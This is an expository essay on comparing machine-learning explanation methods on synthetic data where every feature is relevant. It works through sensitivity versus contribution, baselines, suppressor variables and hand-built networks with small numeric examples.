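# Comparing explanation methods on data where every input feature is relevant

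## What is being compared, and why the data should be clean

Explanation methods are algorithms that score how much each part of an input mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. Much of the interest in them comes from neural networks, whose calculations are too long for anyone to follow. Dozens of methods now exist, and they often score the same prediction differently. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said that they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said that they had often run into disagreement. Experimenters can investigate what such a disagreement means by running the methods on data whose relevant inputs they already know, and in particular on data in which every input is relevant.

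### Models, features and scores

A model here is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns a number. Training adjusts the function's internal settings until its outputs fit a set of examples. Each number in the list is an input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, a patient's age, or the sea temperature at one point on a grid. A classifier returns one number for each class, and an explanation method explains one of these numbers at a time.

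The method takes the model and one input and returns an attribution, which is a score for every feature. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, a heatmap with the same shape as the input, coloured red where a feature raises the output and blue where it lowers it. When the heatmap is laid over a photograph, some regions are bright and others blank, and a viewer can easily assume that brightness measures a single quantity called importance. But 24 of the 25 data scientists in the disagreement study thought that scores from different methods are not directly comparable.

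### Sensitivity and contribution

"Importance" covers at least two quantities, sensitivity and contribution. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. The gradient, the list of the output's partial derivatives with respect to each feature, measures it. Contribution is the share of the output credited to a feature. Calculating what a feature added requires a baseline to subtract, which is a reference input that represents the feature being absent.

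Ancona and colleagues use an imaginary investor to distinguish sensitivity from contribution. A model predicts capital after ten years as C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. The sensitivities are 1.05 and 10, so an investor deciding where to put the next dollar should choose x₂. Now suppose the investor had put $100,000 into x₁ and $1,000 into x₂. The capital is $115,000, of which x₁ contributed $105,000 and x₂ $10,000, relative to a baseline of no investment. An investor who wants to know where this capital came from needs these contributions, which rank x₁ above x₂ even though the model is the same.

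In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use two questions to distinguish sensitivity from contribution in images. Sensitivity concerns "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution concerns "what makes this image a car?" The answers can be very different. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a classifier correctly recognises a rooster partly covered by yellow flowers. A sensitivity heatmap can highlight the flowers, even though they are not evidence of a rooster, because changing those pixels in the right way would uncover more of the bird and raise the score.

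Authors use different terms for sensitivity and contribution. Ancona and colleagues call them "local attribution" and "global attribution", while Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, use "attribution" only for contributions. Using the word for any scores a method returns is more convenient for comparing methods of both kinds. More importantly, Higgs and colleagues tested different kinds of method against different references. Their neural network forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a classic set of equations for chaotic motion, from three inputs. From these equations they derived one reference for sensitivity and separate references for contribution, depending on whether the baseline is built into the method or chosen by the user.

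### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can also be good in two senses. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misrepresents the model's reasoning.

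Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a fictional system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though no heatmap would reflect anything the model had done. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility. A person who could judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, make the same point with a photograph of a cat. Highlighted ears make sense to a viewer, but this doesn't prove that the network based its decision on the ears.

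*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports experiments that support this distinction, using image models trained with various schemes meant to steer them towards the right evidence. Two of the schemes improved plausibility more consistently than they improved fidelity, the paper's term for faithfulness. A third could strengthen the models' preference for the foreground while fidelity fell.

Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers use indirect tests instead, and according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the results can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model and must differ from it somewhere. Scores must also be judged against a stated quantity, because the same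 list of numbers may describe the model's sensitivity to each feature perfectly but each feature's contribution poorly.

### What a blank region can mean

Suppose two methods explain a model's prediction for the same photograph, and one highlights a region that the other leaves blank. The region may be irrelevant to the task, it may be informative but unused by the model, or the model may use it and the second method missed it. With ordinary photographs or patient records, the experimenter has no independent record of which features were relevant, let alone which ones the model used, and so cannot tell which of these is true.

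*Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (Han and Kim, 2026) studies networks that estimate from ultrasound video how much blood the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle, plainly the relevant region, with a patchwork of surrounding pixels and compared the effect with that of replacing an equally large region elsewhere. In 62% of cases for one of their two networks, the prediction depended on neither the ventricle nor the region the heatmap highlighted. Yet in those cases the heatmap overlapped the ventricle at about 3.4 times the rate of random maps. Han and Kim acknowledge that the network may have picked up equivalent information from the surrounding muscle. Even so, a heatmap that highlights a relevant region does not establish that the model uses that region.

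Explanation methods also miss features that a model uses. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) tested methods on networks whose workings were known, so the experimenters could tell which inputs affected the output. Only two methods produced heatmaps that fully matched those inputs, and only on a single counting task. In all other cases, the methods overlooked some relevant inputs or highlighted inputs that had no effect.

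Low scores are also hard to interpret because a ranking always puts some feature last, even if every feature matters. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) examined the features that two popular methods, SHAP and LIME, ranked lowest on data about house prices and wine. On average, 26–33% of these supposedly irrelevant features still shifted predictions or explanations by more than the set tolerance. One explanation the paper offers is that all the features mattered. Even a score of exactly zero is not a safe sign of irrelevance. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, question that reading of zero and note that in their earlier tests many methods gave scores above zero to inputs that carried no information.

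A clean dataset is one in which every feature is relevant to the target, in a sense that its builder states. If an explanation gives a feature no credit, irrelevance cannot be the reason, but the model may have ignored the feature or the method may have missed it. *OpenXAI* (2022) gives the standard warning that a model may not use the features that determine the labels. If the labels in a synthetic dataset depend on features A and B but the trained model relies on C and D, an explanation that correctly names C and D will fail a test against the known answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human-provided labels has a similar basis, since what the model should have used may differ from what it did use.

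Mamalakis and colleagues built a nearly clean dataset from simulated sea temperatures at 458 grid points, each of which adds its own term to the target. They generated a million samples so that the network could learn the function almost perfectly, and it explained slightly more than 99% of the variation in new data. They argue that explanation methods can be fairly judged against the known answer only when the network has learned the function this well. But clean data cannot reveal whether a method highlights irrelevant features, because every feature is relevant.

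### One model, three correct answers

Even with a clean dataset, a model that uses every feature and a method that makes no mistake, a relevant feature can still come out blank. A function of three features is enough to show it:

f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5

The three features have the same weight, so if each is 0 or 1, the function acts as a majority vote. Its output is above zero whenever at least two features are 1. For example, at the input (1, 1, 0) the output is 1 + 1 + 0 − 1.5 = 0.5.

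The gradient is (1, 1, 1), since raising any feature by a small amount raises the output by the same amount. Multiplying each entry by the feature's value gives (1, 1, 0). Because the function is linear, these are the features' contributions relative to a baseline of zero. For any other baseline, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 for each feature, the contributions are (0.5, 0.5, −0.5).

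| Calculation | Question it answers | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast does the output rise as this feature rises? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | What did this feature add, compared with a value of 0? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Contribution against 0.5 | What did this feature add, compared with a value of 0.5? | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Depending on the row, a reader who saw only the score for x₃ would conclude that it is as important as the other features, that it is irrelevant, or that it is evidence against the result. Every row is correct, but they measure different things. The third voter's ballot weighs as much as anyone else's. Their no vote changed nothing compared with a ballot on which everyone votes no, but it lowered the total by half a vote compared with an undecided voter, who counts as half a vote.

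Both sets of scores add up to the output minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. The scores against zero add up to 2, which is the output of 0.5 minus the output of −1.5 at (0, 0, 0). The scores against 0.5 add up to 0.5, which is the same output minus the output of 0 at that baseline. The gradient's entries add up to 3, which is the rate at which the output would climb if all three features rose together, and they do not divide the output among the features.

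Moving the baseline to 1 for each feature gives (0, 0, −1), so only x₃ has a nonzero score. A heatmap can also mislead by hiding a real difference. Many heatmaps show only the size of each score, scaled to the largest in the map, so the gradient and the contributions against 0.5 look identical even though their scores for x₃ differ.

The same thing happens in trained networks. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained a network on 2,000 examples generated from four relevant features, three entering through linear terms and one through its square. The gradient was close to 1 for each linear feature, whatever the feature's value. One of these linear features had a mean of 2. Its contribution averaged about 2 against a baseline of zero, but was centred on zero when the baseline was the feature's own mean. Koenen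 and Wright conclude that methods disagree mainly because they use different baselines, and much less because they differ in quality.

That conclusion is somewhat too broad. Their simulated data had no correlated features or interactions, and they scored methods by correlation, which ignores the kind of shift that a change of baseline produces. In the same simulations, gradient times input did noticeably worse on non-linear effects because it was a poor approximation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, go further and argue that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually an ill-posed question. They are right about the three rows of the table, but an explanation can be right or wrong once the quantity and the baseline are fixed. For example, a method that returned (1, 1, 0) as the sensitivities of f would be demonstrably wrong.

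The choice of baseline can even be useful. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a climate study, explained one network's temperature predictions against several baselines and got maps that differed in strength and spatial pattern. It recommends choosing the baseline to suit the scientific question and reporting which one was used.

This determines the order of work when comparing methods. The first step is to prepare the dataset and check that the trained model uses every feature in it. The second is to choose the methods, their baselines and their other settings, so that it is clear which quantity each method calculates. It is worth measuring how well the methods agree with one another and with the known answer, and comparing the results with earlier ones, only after these two steps. The next step is to trace each remaining disagreement to its cause and test the competing explanations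 against the model itself. Users' expectations come last, because a mismatch between a heatmap and what someone hoped to see means little until the heatmap has passed that test.

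## Building a dataset in which every feature matters, and checking that the model uses them

Anyone building a dataset in which every feature is relevant has to choose a definition of "relevant", because researchers use definitions that agree on simple data but conflict on some very small examples. They also have to check the trained model, since a network can predict well while ignoring a feature it was expected to use.

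### Strong and weak relevance

Testing features one at a time can miss relevant ones. Suppose we call a feature relevant if knowing its value changes the probabilities of the target. Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, point out that this definition fails on parity, where the target is 1 if an odd number of features are 1 and 0 otherwise. If each feature is a fair coin flip, knowing one of them doesn't change the probability that the total is odd, so none counts as relevant, even though you need all of them to work out the target.

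Kohavi and John propose two degrees of relevance instead. Both refer to the best possible predictor, one that knows all the probabilities behind the data. A feature is strongly relevant if removing it alone makes this predictor worse. In symbols, feature Xᵢ is strongly relevant if there are possible values xᵢ of the feature, y of the target and sᵢ of all the other features for which

P(Y = y | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Sᵢ = sᵢ) ≠ P(Y = y | Sᵢ = sᵢ).

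A feature is weakly relevant if it would improve predictions made from some subset of the other features but is not strongly relevant. All remaining features are irrelevant.

One of their examples contains all three kinds of feature. It has five binary features, where X₄ is always the opposite of X₂ and X₅ the opposite of X₃. The target is 1 when X₁ and X₂ differ, which is the XOR rule, or parity for two features. X₁ is strongly relevant. X₂ and X₄ are weakly relevant, since a predictor can use either one in place of the other. X₃ and X₅ are irrelevant.

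This kind of redundancy is easy to create by accident. Programmers often encode a category such as colour as 0/1 features, one for each colour. With four colours, any three of these features determine the fourth, so none is strongly relevant even if colour decides the target.

Strong relevance is the better standard for a clean dataset, because a model can ignore a feature that is only weakly relevant and still make no mistakes. If the features determine the target exactly and each one is strongly relevant, a model that ignores any of them must make mistakes, which can show up in its accuracy.

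Even strong relevance is a property of the whole dataset, and a feature has it if it matters for some inputs. In a majority vote among three people, each vote is strongly relevant, but when all three vote yes, changing any one vote has no effect, and an explanation of that result can correctly show this.

### A feature that carries no information about the target

The two approaches conflict most sharply over suppressors. A suppressor is a feature that is independent of the target by itself but helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Let the target z be −1 or 1 with equal probability. Let d be a disturbance that has nothing to do with z and is equally likely to be −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The model receives two features:

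x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The model f = x₁ − x₂ recovers z exactly. Someone who saw only x₁ could do no better than 60% accuracy, because most values of x₁ are ambiguous. For example, x₁ = 3 could mean that z = 1 and x₂ = 2, or that z = −1 and x₂ = 4. Someone who saw only x₂ would be guessing, with 50% accuracy.

x₂ is strongly relevant by Kohavi and John's definition, since removing it lowers the best predictor's accuracy from 100% to 60%, but it is irrelevant by the one-feature-at-a-time definition. Both descriptions of the data are correct because x₂ is a suppressor. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) explains that a suppressor is independent of the target but becomes dependent on it once the other feature is known.

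Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a more realistic example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model may use age to correct the blood pressure reading. Lighting or weather could play the same role in photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI* acknowledges that it is hard to estimate how much suppressors distort explanations in practice, and the answer may differ considerably between fields.

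For an input with z = 1 and d = 2, the features are (3, 2) and the output is 1. The gradient is (1, −1), so the output is equally sensitive to both features, but in opposite directions. Gradient times input gives (3, −2), which for this linear model are the contributions against a baseline of zero. A heatmap of these scores would show x₂ as substantial evidence against the outcome, even though the two are statistically unrelated.

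### Signal and distractor

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), an influential analysis of this problem, contrasts the needs of a surgeon and an engineer. The surgeon needs to know where in the brain a function is located. The engineer wants to read a paralysed patient's intentions from brain signals, and can use any weights that predict them accurately. The surgeon could be misled by reading the same weights as a map of where the function is located.

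In one example, two groups of recordings differ on average only in the first of two channels, but the noise in the channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, even though the second channel alone is almost uncorrelated with the group (0.04). Combining the channels raises the correlation from 0.83 for the first channel alone to 0.92, because the second helps remove noise. The largest weight therefore doesn't show where the groups differ, and would mislead a surgeon who used it to decide where to cut.

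Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that extracts the target from the measurements. It has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise at the same time, and nobody can tell from a single weight which of these jobs it is doing. A pattern describes the opposite direction, from the target to the measurements, and shows which channels contain the signal. For a linear model with one output, they convert a filter w into a pattern a with the formula

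a = Σₓw / var(ŝ),

where Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the features and var(ŝ) is the variance of the model's output. In the running example, z has a variance of 1 and d has a variance of 8. The rows of Σₓ are therefore (9, 8) and (8, 8). Multiplying them by the weights (1, −1) gives 9 − 8 = 1 and 8 − 8 = 0. The output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in x₁ alone. The calculation needs the covariance of the data, so nobody could have done it from the model's weights.

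In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) applied this analysis to explanation methods for neural networks. They split each input into a signal, which carries the information about the target, and a distractor, which does not. Here, (3, 2) is the signal (1, 0) plus the distractor (2, 2). The weights have to cancel the distractor, so the distractor largely determines their direction. If the second sensor recorded the disturbance at double strength, so that x₂ = 2d, the exact model would be x₁ − 0.5x₂. The sensitivity to x₂ would halve, although the signal would not change.

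The split also explains the scores (3, −2). Multiplying the weights by the signal gives (1, 0), and multiplying them by the distractor gives (2, −2). The distractor's two parts cancel in the output, but both still appear in the heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues propose PatternAttribution, which estimates the signal from the training data and multiplies the weights by the signal alone. In the example, it returns (1, 0).

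Both (3, −2) and (1, 0) add up to the output of 1, so completeness cannot be used to choose between them. The difference again comes from the baseline, since a baseline of zero gives (3, −2), while a baseline of (2, 2), the distractor in this input, gives (1, 0). Kindermans and colleagues make a similar point about deep Taylor decomposition, which explains each neuron relative to a reference point. They say that choosing this point amounts to estimating the distractor.

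They also found signs of suppression in VGG-16, a real image classifier. Signal directions learned from data captured more of the information about a neuron's output than the directions of its weights did. This suggests that many of the weights cancel distractors, but they measured this neuron by neuron, so the result does not show which pixels act as suppressors.

### Should a suppressor receive credit?

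In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) worked out how popular explanation methods handle a suppressor. They analyzed a problem with two features that have correlated Gaussian noise, where only the first feature is related to the target. The best classifier's weight on the second feature is proportional to the correlation, so that weight is zero only when the noise is uncorrelated.

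Most of the methods give the suppressor a nonzero score. These include the gradient; SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features; LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input; and permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the running example, shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 16, almost as much as shuffling x₁, which raises it to 18.

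Integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the path from a baseline to the input, also assigns importance to the suppressor. Wilming and colleagues give a quadratic formula for this method that cannot be right for a linear model. For a linear model, the score is the weight times the difference between the feature and its baseline. Their conclusion still holds with the correct formula, except when the suppressor equals its baseline.

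Patterns, PatternAttribution and marginal plots are among the methods that give the suppressor zero importance, and these methods account for how the features vary together. Marginal plots average the model's output over all cases that share a value of the feature. In the running example, this average is 0 for every value of x₂.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that crediting suppressors defeats the purposes people use explanations for. A doctor who sees a high score for age will probably conclude that age is linked to the disease. An auditor who sees a high score for a protected attribute may accuse the model of discriminating, when the model is only removing that attribute's influence from another feature. A patient who changes a suppressor may change the model's output but not the disease. Their statistical association property requires that a method give a feature a non-zero score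 only if the feature is statistically associated with the target.

They even question whether the model in an example like this "uses" x₂. If the disturbance d changes in the world, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same.

The argument for giving x₂ credit is that the model's output depends on it. Replacing x₂ = 2 with 0 while leaving x₁ at 3 raises the output from 1 to 3. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues themselves cite an axiom that covers this case, called "sensitivity" (a rule for explanation methods, not the quantity that a gradient measures). Under this axiom, if an input and its baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. With the input (3, 2) and the baseline (3, 0), the axiom requires a non-zero score for x₂ and the statistical association property forbids one, so no method can satisfy both. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues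 regard such axioms as sensible checks that don't show whether an explanation is correct, but anyone comparing methods still has to choose between the two requirements.

In parity data, no single feature is associated with the target, so a method with the statistical association property must assign no importance to any feature, even though the target depends on all of them. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at features one by one is not enough. Their example, the product of two 0/1 features, does not show this, because the product's average rises from 1/4 to 1/2 when one of the features is 1. XOR would be a valid example because neither feature alone is associated with the target.

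They solve this by using knowledge of what causes what. In their main example, a patient's blood glucose rises with diabetes and also with the carbohydrates eaten at breakfast. Under ordinary Shapley values, which average how much a prediction changes as each feature becomes known, a large breakfast counts as evidence against diabetes. Their modified version is calculated as if the other features were set by intervention instead of merely observed, so the breakfast gets no credit. For XOR with independent features, both features keep their credit, so this version handles both hard cases as its designers would want. It requires the causal structure, which is often unknown for real data but is specified by the builder of a synthetic dataset.

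I would not call the ordinary answer about breakfast a mistake, however.

A doctor who learns that a patient with high glucose has just eaten a large breakfast should think diabetes less likely. This inference is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that large breakfasts prevent diabetes. Sarpong and Commey similarly warn that most attribution methods calculate associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these can be interpreted causally only under assumptions that authors rarely state.

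x₂ should therefore receive credit in a test of faithfulness, because the model's output depends on it, but not when the question is about the disease or the brain. *Feature salience* (2026) describes what can happen when people confuse the two. A network may use a watermark purely to cancel noise, and an engineer who sees it highlighted may "correct" the network and needlessly make it less accurate. The engineer cannot tell from attributions alone whether the network is doing this or has learned to infer the answer from the watermark. The simplest policy for a clean dataset is to leave out suppressors, unless they are what is being studied, and to state in which sense the remaining features are relevant.

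### Four ways to build the data

Builders can choose among several constructions, and each one settles some questions about the correct scores and leaves others open.

| Construction | Is each relevant feature associated with the target by itself? | What the builder knows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive function | Yes, if the features are independent | Sensitivity and contribution at every input, given a baseline | How methods treat interactions |
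| Majority vote | Yes, all equally | All features have the same standing | How to divide credit for a single result |
| Parity | No | Flipping any feature always flips the target | The gradient |
| Planted features | Usually | Where the signal is | How much each planted feature should get |

In an additive function, each feature adds its own term to the target, as in the sea-temperature data of Mamalakis and colleagues. A feature's contribution is its term at the input minus its term at the baseline, regardless of the other features' values. Take y = x₁ + x₂² at the input (1, 3), with a baseline of zero. The contributions are (1, 9) and the gradient is (1, 6). Gradient times input gives (1, 18), twice the correct contribution for x₂, so even this simple function can reveal an approximation error. But an additive function cannot test how a method divides a joint effect between features. If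 y = x₁x₂, removing either feature removes the whole product, and any division of it between the two depends on a convention.

A majority vote includes interactions while keeping the features interchangeable. With three independent voters, each vote matches the result 75% of the time, so each is both strongly relevant and associated with the target. Because the features are interchangeable, those with the same value and the same baseline should get the same score, and this is the known answer to check explanations against. The scores also depend on whether the output being explained is the winner or the vote total. When all three vote yes, changing any single vote lowers the total by one but does not change the winner.

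Parity removes the ambiguity about which features matter for a particular input, because flipping any feature flips the target every time. Its weakness is that the data say nothing about what happens between 0 and 1. These two functions both calculate XOR perfectly:

f = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

g = (x₁ − x₂)²

At the input (1, 1), the gradient of f is (−1, −1) and the gradient of g is (0, 0). Two models that agree on every possible input can therefore have different sensitivities, and a blank gradient map for g would be correct. To test gradients on parity, an experimenter has to derive the correct answer from the model's formula, since the dataset does not supply one.

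The fourth construction plants relevant features in a background that is meant to be irrelevant, so it can reveal false alarms, which clean data cannot. The simulation by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues has 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid. The signal appears in the upper-left and lower-left corners, and a much stronger distractor appears in the upper-left and upper-right corners. The upper-right corner therefore contains no signal, but a classifier can use it to help remove the distractor from the upper left. The remaining noise is also correlated across the grid, so other background channels may be useful as suppressors too. A method that highlights them may be describing the classifier correctly. A background tests for false alarms about the model only if it contains nothing the model can use, as with a uniform colour.

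### Why a model may ignore relevant features

Suppose two features are identical and both equal the target. The models x₁, x₂, (x₁ + x₂)/2 and 2x₁ − x₂ all make perfect predictions. When both features are 1, the features' contributions relative to a baseline of zero are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1), respectively. Nothing in the data favours any one of these models, and a faithful explanation has to match the one that training produced.

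In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on just two images, one for each class, and it behaved like the first of these models. One image showed a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one at the edge, and the other showed two round objects arranged in a similar way. The network classified both images correctly. When shown the central and edge objects separately, it was right every time with the edge objects but only half the time with the central ones, which is no better than guessing. An explanation that highlighted only the edge would have been faithful, but it would have scored lower when compared with the planted objects. Perfect accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a network uses every planted object, though two training images are far too few to show how often networks ignore some of them.

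The same problem affects graph neural networks, which make predictions about graphs, or sets of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule. Any of several substructures may be enough to determine a graph's label, and a network may learn one of them or another rule altogether. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, a work on evaluating explanations of these networks, warns of this danger in its title.

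Another cause, besides redundancy, is that some learners cannot represent the target. Kohavi and John describe a target that is 1 when X₁ and X₂ are both 1 or when X₃ is 1. All three features are strongly relevant, but a learner that can only join conditions with "and" does best by using X₃ alone, which is right for seven of the eight possible inputs. They also report that naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats features as independent within each class, improves on an artificial dataset with a symmetric target when any one feature is removed.

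### Checking the trained model

The easiest check is to measure the model's accuracy on held-out data, which it did not see in training, and compare it with the best accuracy possible without a given feature. For parity, that best is 50%, so a much higher accuracy shows that the model uses every feature on at least some inputs. For a majority vote among three voters, it is 75%. Among 101 voters, it is 96%, because a single vote rarely decides the result, so an accuracy of 95% would not show that the model uses any particular vote.

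This standard is demanding. The sea-temperature network explained slightly more than 99% of the variation, but if its 458 grid points each accounted for an equal and independent share, it could have ignored four of them and still scored that high. When there are only a few binary features, an experimenter can test every combination. Ten features, for example, have only 1,024. If every feature is strongly relevant and the model gets every combination right, it cannot be ignoring any feature.

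Held-out accuracy cannot show whether a model uses redundant features, because the held-out data contain the same redundancy. To test this, the experimenter has to change one feature while holding the others fixed and see whether the output changes. The best inputs for this test are those where the change should alter the target. In a three-way majority vote, these are the cases where the other two votes are split. When the other two agree, the output should stay the same, so an unchanged output does not show that the model ignores the feature.

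Interventions can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If two features are always identical, changing only one produces a combination that never occurs in the data. The output still provides some information about the function, but training did not shape the function for that input. Zhang and colleagues built some networks that respond unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, so painting over a pixel in such a colour can change the output even if the pixel was unimportant. Binary datasets that contain every combination of feature values avoid this problem.

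The size of the change should not be used as the known answer either, because some explanation methods work by making exactly this kind of change and would be scored against their own results. In a related point, Wilming and colleagues say that common measures of faithfulness can themselves be regarded as explanation methods. At this stage the experimenter only needs to establish whether the model uses the feature.

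Training the network from several random seeds shows whether the result depends on the seed. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* studied graph networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. Networks trained from different seeds gave inconsistent explanations, which the study traced to redundancy in the explanations. Combining several networks reduced the harm, although the redundancy was difficult to remove. When explanations differ between runs, repeating the interventions on each network can help identify the cause. If the intervention results also differ, the networks have probably learned different functions, whereas matching results suggest the explanation method is at fault.

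### Building the network by hand

The most certain way to know which features a network uses is to set its weights by hand. The vote-counting function f = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 is a network of this kind, with a single neuron. Zhang and colleagues did the same on a larger scale. Their main network classifies images containing patches of several colours by which colour covers the most pixels.

Its first part detects colours. The basic component is a ReLU, a standard network unit that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. For whole numbers, the combination

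ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting two of these units gives a detector for one exact number. Three such detectors, for a pixel's red, green and blue values, recognise one exact colour: the network adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, so the result is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the matching pixels. One version has 17 layers and 675,033 weights and other parameters, so it is comparable in scale to a small trained image classifier.

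This design guarantees that adding or removing any pixel of a patch changes the output, and that every pixel of the same colour counts equally. Pixels of other colours lower the chosen colour's probability, because the network converts its totals into probabilities in which raising one lowers the others. The experimenter therefore knows which pixels should get positive scores and which should get negative ones.

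Even here, the known answer covers only each pixel's contribution, since replacing a patch pixel with background lowers the count by exactly one. It doesn't tell us what the gradient should be. A colour detector's output peaks when the colour matches exactly and falls if a colour value rises or drops slightly, so there is no single slope at that point. A gradient map with unequal scores across a patch may therefore still correctly describe the network's sensitivity.

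Hand-built networks also differ from trained ones in ways that could affect the results, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They treat their test as a one-sided check, in which failure shows that a method was unfaithful to at least one network, but a pass doesn't rule out failure on others. A network trained on clean data is closer to what people use, but the experimenter has to infer what it learned. Running the same methods on both kinds of network helps to separate errors in the explanation from uncertainty about what the network learned, because training can't be the reason a method misses a feature in the hand-built network.

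## Choosing and configuring the explanation methods

A hand-built network also makes it easy to see what each explanation method calculates, because a reader can check every number. This one takes three votes, each 0 or 1, and returns the winner:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

f = h₁ − h₂

With one yes vote or none, both hidden neurons return 0, and so does the network. With two yes votes, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0. With three, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. The output is 1 in both cases, so the network gets the majority right for all eight possible inputs.

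Now suppose all three vote yes. The three votes should get equal scores, but that score can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the method and its settings.

### Methods based on the gradient

The gradient method uses one backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, to find the slope ∂f/∂xᵢ for each feature. When all three vote yes, a slight increase in one vote raises h₁ and h₂ by the same amount, so the gradient is correctly (0, 0, 0).

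Taking the absolute value or the square of the gradient hides the direction of the effect. For the suppressor model, a gradient of (1, −1) becomes (1, 1). *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) describes the squared variant. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues found in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that absolute values gave clearer pictures for photographs, where the same object may be lighter or darker than its background. In handwritten digits the strokes are always white, so the sign is informative.

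Smilkov and colleagues noticed that gradients can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical. Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

(1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xᵢ, calculated at x + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends noise with a standard deviation σ of 10–20% of the range of input values, and reports little change beyond 50 samples. These values were chosen by eye on image classifiers, so other data may need different ones. In the voting network, the gradient is nonzero only when the noisy total falls between 1 and 2. With σ = 0.2 this happens in about 0.2% of samples, so most runs of 50 samples return exactly zero. With σ = 0.5 the average gradient is 0.11 for each vote.

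Adding noise can also push features outside their valid range, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples. Binary features are especially likely to leave the range, since half of all noisy values around 0 or 1 fall outside it. Another setting is whether to average the gradients or their absolute values. Gradients of 1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1. Sarpong and Commey explain that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, whereas the average of absolute values is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

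Gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, also returns (0, 0, 0) here. Its baseline is fixed at zero, so the encoding of the data implicitly determines what the baseline represents. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. Ancona and colleagues scaled their digit images so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made zero a mid-grey between the two.

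Integrated gradients avoids flat spots by averaging the slope along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x′ and x

On the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), the vote total rises from 0 to 3. The slope is 1 on the third of the path where the total is between 1 and 2, and 0 elsewhere. Each vote therefore scores 1/3, and the scores add up to 1, as completeness requires. Integrated gradients always satisfies completeness because adding up a function's slope along a path gives its total change.

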